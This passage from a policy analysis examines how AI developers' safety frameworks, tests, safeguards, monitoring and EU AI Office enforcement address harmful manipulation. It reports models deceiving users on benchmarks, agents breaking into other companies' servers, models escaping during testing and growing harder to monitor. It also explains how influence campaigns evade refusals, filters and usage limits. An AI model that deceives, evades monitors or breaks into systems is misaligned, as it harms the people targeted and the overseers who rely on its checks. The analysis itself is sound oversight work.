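| Harmful computer use | 112 tasks in surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale | Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%; Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each refused 79.5% |

The first and third results seem inconsistent because they measure different things. An election request is easy to recognise when someone types it into a chat, but harder to recognise in the series of clicks and posts a model makes when it controls a computer. The model refused 79.5% of 112 tasks, so it went along with about 23. Anthropic's summary doesn't break the figure down, so some or most of those 23 may have nothing to do with influencing people. The test also leaves out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

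Only the second of the three tests covers a chatbot flattering its own user, a case that the Code's definition and Google's manipulation level both largely miss. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and it sets no threshold for them in the summary.

### xAI treats deception as a tendency

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the Code came out. According to the Future of Life Institute, it concentrates on two overarching risks, malicious use and loss of control. It sorts concrete scenarios by how easily users can abuse a model, by the model's "concerning propensities", and by capabilities that have both good and bad uses. A tendency to deceive the user belongs to the second group.

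xAI did set a number for deception. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state something it believes is false when a user or its instructions put pressure on it. That is measurable, which is more than Google can claim for its manipulation level, but it is very lenient. A model that lied 45% of the time would pass.

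xAI's figure also measures the wrong thing for most of the Code's scenarios, which don't require the model to deceive its user. A consultancy that has a model write ten thousand fake letters knows what the model is doing. The Code's tiers have to rest on capabilities, so the figure could supplement a manipulation tier but not replace one. The missing capability measure matters because Grok 4.20 was among the models that beat expert persuaders.

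For malicious use, xAI defined catastrophic events by expected deaths and economic damage, much as OpenAI does, so a stolen election would rarely qualify. xAI also kept discretion over release decisions. The Future of Life Institute quotes the company's view that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and found no internal body assigned to oversee the framework.

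xAI's August 2025 framework is probably no longer its latest, because California's law has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. The August text still shows what the company wrote when its commitments under the safety chapter were new.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Microsoft and Amazon both published frameworks in February 2025, five months before the Code, and neither lists manipulation. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets critical thresholds for these weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research.

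Both texts predate the Code, so they can't show whether signing it changed anything. Any change would appear in a later version, or in the framework that each company has to give the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. Microsoft sells access to many models from other developers, but the Act places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider, which is normally the company that developed it. OpenAI has to assess its models even when a customer uses them through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft has to assess the models it develops itself.

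Mistral's approach to manipulation is harder to determine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the 2025 versions of twelve published company policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. Mistral had no published policy to include. In July 2026, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for its safety framework. Mistral could still have a confidential framework for the AI Office.

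Mistral's low scores on the manipulation benchmarks from Emmerson and colleagues give more reason for concern. A company whose models rarely refuse to manipulate people has to rely more on other safeguards, and outsiders would want to know what those are.

### Meta, bound by the Act but not the Code

Meta did not sign the Code, so it does not have to treat manipulation as a specified systemic risk. When it announced that decision, its Frontier AI Framework was at version 1.1, dated 14 July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, works back to the threat scenarios that could cause them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. The most urgent areas were cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

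Manipulation would struggle to meet those criteria for the reasons it failed OpenAI's, and "uniquely" makes it harder still.

Meta still has duties under Article 55, so if it left manipulation out of its assessment, it would have to justify that choice under the Act alone. If it compared its measures with the Code in a gap analysis, as the Commission suggests, it would find nothing in version 1.1 of its framework that corresponds to the Code's entry on manipulation.

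Meta's framework may also have changed since then, because the same Californian law applies to Meta. The practical difference between Meta and a signatory that says little about manipulation is smaller than it looks, because both must give the AI Office an account of their systemic risks. The signatory, however, has already accepted that manipulation is one of those risks.

### The companies compared

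The table adds Google and OpenAI so that all the large developers appear together. "None known" means that no public test for manipulation is on record for that company, though the company may still have run one.

| Company | Signed | Manipulation threshold | Tests published | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Whole Code | Yes, exploratory and without numbers | Nine experiments on people; results for Gemini models | April 2026 |
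| OpenAI | Whole Code | None; its EU framework names the risk but has no tier | Persuasion ratings up to GPT-4.5, early 2025 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | None in the RSP; the compliance framework covers manipulation and, by Anthropic's description, has tiers | Simulated influence campaigns; election and misleading-user tests | July 2026 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | None; a limit on lying in a benchmark | None known beyond deception | August 2025 |
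| Microsoft | Whole Code | None | None known | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Whole Code | None | None known | February 2025 |
| Mistral | Whole Code | No published framework in METR's 2025 comparison | None known | 2025 |
| Meta | No | None | None known | July 2025 |

The three companies at the top of the table look better partly because their documents are the most recent. A row dated 2025 describes a company before enforcement began in August 2026, and may understate the current practices of one that has since caught up.

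### What Measure 10.2 lets outsiders check

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must outline the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations in place. Signatories don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

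The condition lets the company make the first judgement about what is necessary. METR reflected this in the August 2025 version of its template framework, in which a developer promises to publish summaries "as necessary". In the November version, METR changed this so that the developer commits to publishing them so the public can hold it to account, which goes further than the Code.

Outsiders can learn a good deal from what companies publish. OpenAI's May 2026 summary showed that the company has no manipulation tier, and comparing Anthropic's descriptions from December 2025 and July 2026 shows that Anthropic added manipulation to its list of risks between those dates.

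Readers of a summary can't check the assessment itself. A summary might report that a model is "below the manipulation tier" without revealing the score, the size of the safety margin, how hard the testers tried, or whether the tier was set so high that no model would reach it for years. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, including sample outputs from the tests, and can ask for the internal records that signatories must keep for at least ten years under Measure 10.1, as the Future of Life Institute sets out.

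Outsiders also cannot infer much from a missing summary. The company might have decided that publication was unnecessary, it might have a model that qualifies for the exemption, it might have no model in the top class, or it might not have done the work.

There is a decent argument that "necessary" should require more disclosure for manipulation than for the other named risks. Much of the defence against a manipulation campaign lies with people outside the company, such as election authorities, platforms and journalists, who can prepare better if they know how persuasive the newest models are. A would-be manipulator would learn very little from a published persuasion score that he couldn't find out by trying the model. A company would still be right to withhold the successful conversations, as the UK AI Security Institute mostly did.

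### What independent grades measure

The best-known outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, published in July, the Institute collected evidence on nine companies, partly through a survey, and an independent panel graded them on 37 indicators in six areas. One of these areas, safety frameworks, has four indicators. The grades follow the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

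| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The other three companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are Chinese. The index does not cover Microsoft and Amazon, the two signatories for which an outside check would be most useful.

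These grades are a poor guide to how companies handle manipulation. Google has published the only fully described manipulation level, but it scores below OpenAI, which has no manipulation level. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scores higher on frameworks than xAI and Mistral, which signed. The index measures how companies manage severe risks in general, and a well-organised framework can still omit one of them, so this isn't a flaw. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the related point that the scores are more useful for judging how companies govern themselves than for ranking their products.

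The Institute's working papers are more informative than its grades. For the previous edition, it compared the frameworks in force in 2025 with each of the Code's measures and recorded what each company had written on identifying, analysing and governing risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), for example, found no clear link between OpenAI's indicators and particular tests. The Institute had to work mostly from public documents, so a company would have earned no credit for a good EU framework that it kept private. An AI Office official could use the same method on the frameworks' confidential versions.

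Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models improved. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports and safety roadmap in Anthropic's February rewrite as more transparent, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

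### Two readings of a silent framework

One reading of the table is that the gaps don't matter much. A company can keep a narrow global policy for the risks it considers most catastrophic and deal with manipulation in a document that only the AI Office sees in full. The Code doesn't require a single global framework, and the safety chapter's duties are owed to the AI Office, not the public. Anthropic is good evidence for this reading, because someone who read only its RSP would wrongly conclude that the company ignores election manipulation.

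The other reading is that a developer's silence on manipulation usually means it hasn't done the work. The evidence is OpenAI, which also kept a narrow global policy and a separate EU framework. The EU framework lacked a measurable manipulation tier, at least in its published summary. If one of the richest developers hadn't produced one by May 2026, it seems unlikely that Mistral or Amazon had a better one that they hadn't published.

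Most signatories whose models are classed as posing systemic risk have probably sent the AI Office a document that names harmful manipulation, because leaving out one of only four compulsory risks would be an obvious breach. It is much less likely that most of those documents define a manipulation risk tier that another team could measure. I would give more weight to a company's silence on manipulation if it has published an EU summary that omits the risk, and very little if its only public text predates the Code.

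If companies began publishing summaries with manipulation scores, the charitable reading would quickly become more plausible. If the AI Office found that several confidential frameworks had the same gap as OpenAI's, the problem would look less like neglect by individual companies and more like a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet.

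## Mitigation, monitoring and supervision after release

A company that can't yet measure how well its model manipulates people still has to limit the harm after release. OpenAI's May 2026 framework relies mainly on post-release measures such as monitoring. These measures work only if the developer can recognise a manipulation campaign in progress, which is rarely possible from a single message.

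### Safeguards and how a campaign gets around them

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes withstanding attempts to break them. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, none specific to manipulation. The most relevant are training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to it in stages.

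Refusals stop people who say they want to manipulate others. They do little against a campaign split into requests that each look harmless. A request to explain why a fuel tax would hurt a retired farmer, for example, could come from a farmers' union or a foreign influence operation. Refusing all persuasive writing would make the product much less useful.

Filters, which are separate systems that check requests and answers, have a problem with numbers. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them belong to influence campaigns. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all these figures are invented):

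1,000 × 0.9 = 900 correct flags

99,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, so the developer couldn't block every flagged conversation or pay people to read them all. Looking for patterns across accounts would work better, such as a hundred customers who share a payment card and keep asking for the same argument in different voices.

Usage limits make manipulation campaigns easier to detect, mainly because they force the operator to run many accounts and hide the links between them. For example, if a campaign wants the model to talk to 100,000 voters a day, with six exchanges each, it needs 600,000 replies a day. With a hypothetical limit of 200 replies per account per day, it would need 3,000 accounts. At €20 a month each, these would cost €60,000 a month, which would deter an amateur but not a government. Usage limits don't work for business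 customers, who pay for high volume, so the developer has to check who those customers are and what they are sending.

With staged access, vetted users get a model first, and the developer admits others as monitoring shows how people use it. Withholding ordinary writing help would achieve little, since older models can already write well. A developer could instead stage access to the functions that turn writing into a campaign, such as bulk messaging, cloned voices and control of social media accounts, and keep them restricted in the weeks before a major election. Staged access is weakest when people reach the model through another firm's product. If a political consultancy uses a marketing tool built on the model, the developer may know only the firm that built the tool.

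Filters, usage limits and staged access depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these safeguards and can often train away its refusals. Under Measure 5.1, signatories must take their release strategy into account, and for an open model the decision to release is nearly the developer's last point of control.

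The Code's list also includes tools that help others reduce the risk. These may be the most useful option for manipulation, because a developer that finds a network of suspicious accounts can pass the details to the platforms they post on. Labels on AI-generated audio could help a finance ministry expose a cloned voice. Labels hidden in text are less reliable, because rewording the text tends to remove them.

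### What monitoring can see

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market, to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether they need to update their report to the AI Office. Possible methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, watching social media for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories that use the model in their own products, such as a chatbot, have to monitor it there too.

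Each company involved in a campaign sees a different part of it:

| Part of a campaign | Can the model's developer see it? | Can a social media platform see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing | Yes, if it hosts the model | No |
| Fake accounts and their audience | Only if the model operates them | Yes |
| Private chats in another company's app | Only if the model takes part | No |
| Whether anyone changed their mind | Rarely | Rarely |

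Log analysis is little help against an impostor who deceives a finance minister. The first warning would probably come from the ministry, so the developer needs a way for officials to report a suspicious call and get an answer the same day.

Unless a model is exempt for that risk, the measure also requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to their written reasoning where it is available. The signatory can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

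These terms suit persuasion research, which often takes too long to finish before a release. A political science department could recruit its own participants and test whether the model without safeguards changes their views, even if the developer chose not to run that experiment. But the developer still writes the selection criteria and could write them to favor computer scientists. The AI Office could usefully check whether any persuasion researchers have been accepted.

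### Two campaigns that developers caught

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (April 2025) describes a commercial operation that sold political influence to several clients. The operation used Claude to write in the voices of more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X, and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. No post went viral, and the operators seem to have preferred slow, steady contact over reaching a large audience.

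That reach looks small compared with what was needed in the invented election used earlier. The campaign there had to switch 15,000 votes, and one contact in 200 produced a lasting switch, so it had to talk to 3 million voters. At that rate, the real operation would have switched about 250 votes if it had held a full conversation with 50,000 voters in one country, and a like or a short comment is much weaker than a conversation.

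OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes accounts of apparently Russian origin that used ChatGPT to write German posts about Germany's 2025 federal election and to criticise the United States and NATO. The posts appeared on a Telegram channel with fewer than 2,000 subscribers and an X account with roughly 27,000 followers. A follower count is only an upper limit on the attention an account receives, and operators can buy followers.

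Both cases show that monitoring can find campaigns. They are poor evidence that campaigns are generally small, because developers can report only the ones they catch, and careful operators are harder to catch. Both also predate most of the models that beat expert persuaders in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

### When a manipulated election is a serious incident

A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report when its model has led, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident, or when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that this has happened. The deadline under Measure 9.3 depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved. The examples below show how these rules apply to manipulation.

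| Example | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades engineers to shut down a power grid, with irreversible damage | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A deceptive message lets intruders into a political party's servers | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A man dies after a chatbot encourages him to stop his medication | Death | 10 days |
| A campaign illegally uses data on voters' political opinions to target them | Infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
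| A campaign swings an election with false stories but breaks no such law | None that clearly applies | None |

The reporting triggers don't mention elections. The closest is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which must be reported within 15 days. Many campaigns would qualify, because personalised targeting usually needs personal data and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on political opinions. A breach of the Article 5 ban on manipulative AI could also qualify.

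A campaign that relied on volume and invented stories might break neither rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is little help, since its voting rights cover European and municipal elections, not national ones. A successful attack on a national election might therefore not be reportable, which is odd because the Code defines harmful manipulation by the threat to democratic processes. A sensible signatory would report it anyway, because Recital 9 says every measure should be read in light of its purpose.

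The fifteen-day reporting deadline is also slow for an election. If a company discovers a campaign five days before the vote, its report isn't due until ten days after the vote, although waiting that long would be hard to defend because Commitment 9 requires reporting "without undue delay". If the company discovers the campaign six weeks after the vote, its report could arrive more than two weeks later, when the new government may already be in office.

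The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. A company can fill in most of this from its logs after a data breach, but after a campaign to manipulate an election it would have to guess at the harm, because nobody knows how many votes the campaign changed. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

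A campaign that the developer shuts down before it does reportable harm counts as a near miss under the Code. The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses, so the AI Office could first learn of a blocked attempt to swing a European election from the developer's public threat report.

### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report is the AI Office's main source of information about a model. Under Measures 7.1 to 7.5, it contains:

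- how the company built the model, how it expects people to use it, and the rules the model should follow, including topics it should refuse and its system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before a conversation
- why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail
- the risk estimates, all relevant test results, the safeguards and their limits, and plans for developing the model over the next six months
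- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

The second item could make a weak manipulation assessment much more useful. A company might argue that its model is safe because it can't send messages by itself and its users are mostly office workers. It would then have to name conditions under which this argument would no longer hold, such as another firm connecting the model to a messaging app with millions of users. If that happens, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report.

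The company must also update it when the model gains new tools, when a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one, or when better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially wrong. Misuse of a rival's model can therefore require a company to reassess its own, as can new research. The UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 results, for example, gave signatories good reason to reopen any assessment that assumed people would remain more persuasive than models. If the company itself makes the change that triggers the update, such as adding a realistic voice, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

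The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions except those that national security law requires. Under Measure 7.7, a company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. If a company releases a model just before an election, the Office might not see the persuasion results until after the vote.

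### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

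The easiest manipulation case to bring would be based on a signatory's own documents. The Office could ask for the signatory's risk tier for manipulation, its risk estimate and the tests behind them, and a missing tier would be obvious. The Office would then have to argue that the missing tier breaches Article 55, because the Code itself creates no obligations.

Proving that a model is too manipulative would be much harder. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Testers there can watch a model try to break into a computer, but finding out whether it would change a voter's mind takes an experiment on people. In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. A few of those posts would need to go to people who study persuasion.

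People outside the Office can also start a case. A firm that builds on a model can formally complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for such firms and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter a lot for manipulation, because employees may be the only people who know the real reason a company raised its tier.

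### The first requests, and what they left out

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests while they were still being sent. On 1 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests about either safety and security or copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

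The safety questions covered model security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq. Providers of models with systemic risk also got extra questions on Article 55. None of these accounts mentions manipulation. An answer about outside testing could still reveal a gap, for instance if a company had hired evaluators for cyber and biological risks but none for persuasion.

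Much of the focus is due to the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and similar incidents at Anthropic. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the news agency dpa that the risks currently lay mainly in cybersecurity. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

All the companies had answered by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This matters for manipulation because a model's written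 reasoning might be the only sign that it is trying to mislead the person it is talking to.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She thought companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim notices and complains, but voters who have talked to a convincing fake account usually don't know there is anything to report. The AI Office should therefore expect to miss even more manipulation than hacking.

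The hacking cases also raise the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). This question mostly doesn't arise for manipulation, because a consultancy or an impostor would normally use a model already on the market, which the Act plainly covers.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their models. The argument for verification is strong in the case of manipulation, because the company chooses the scenario, the test and the risk tier.

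By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have revised the Code, issued guidance on measuring manipulation or opened a formal case about it. The only known official work on the subject is the discussion in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies. The closest thing to new guidance on the safety chapter is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, which interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks and provides a checklist. One way to meet those rules is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run products. That separation is valuable for manipulation, because the person who decides whether a chatbot is too persuasive shouldn't have a bonus that depends on how long people use it.

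On 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, considered AI companions as a possible subject for their advice. If they choose it, their work will cover chatbots that keep lonely users talking for hours, which the Code's definition of harmful manipulation mostly leaves out. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), but it has little to do with manipulation.
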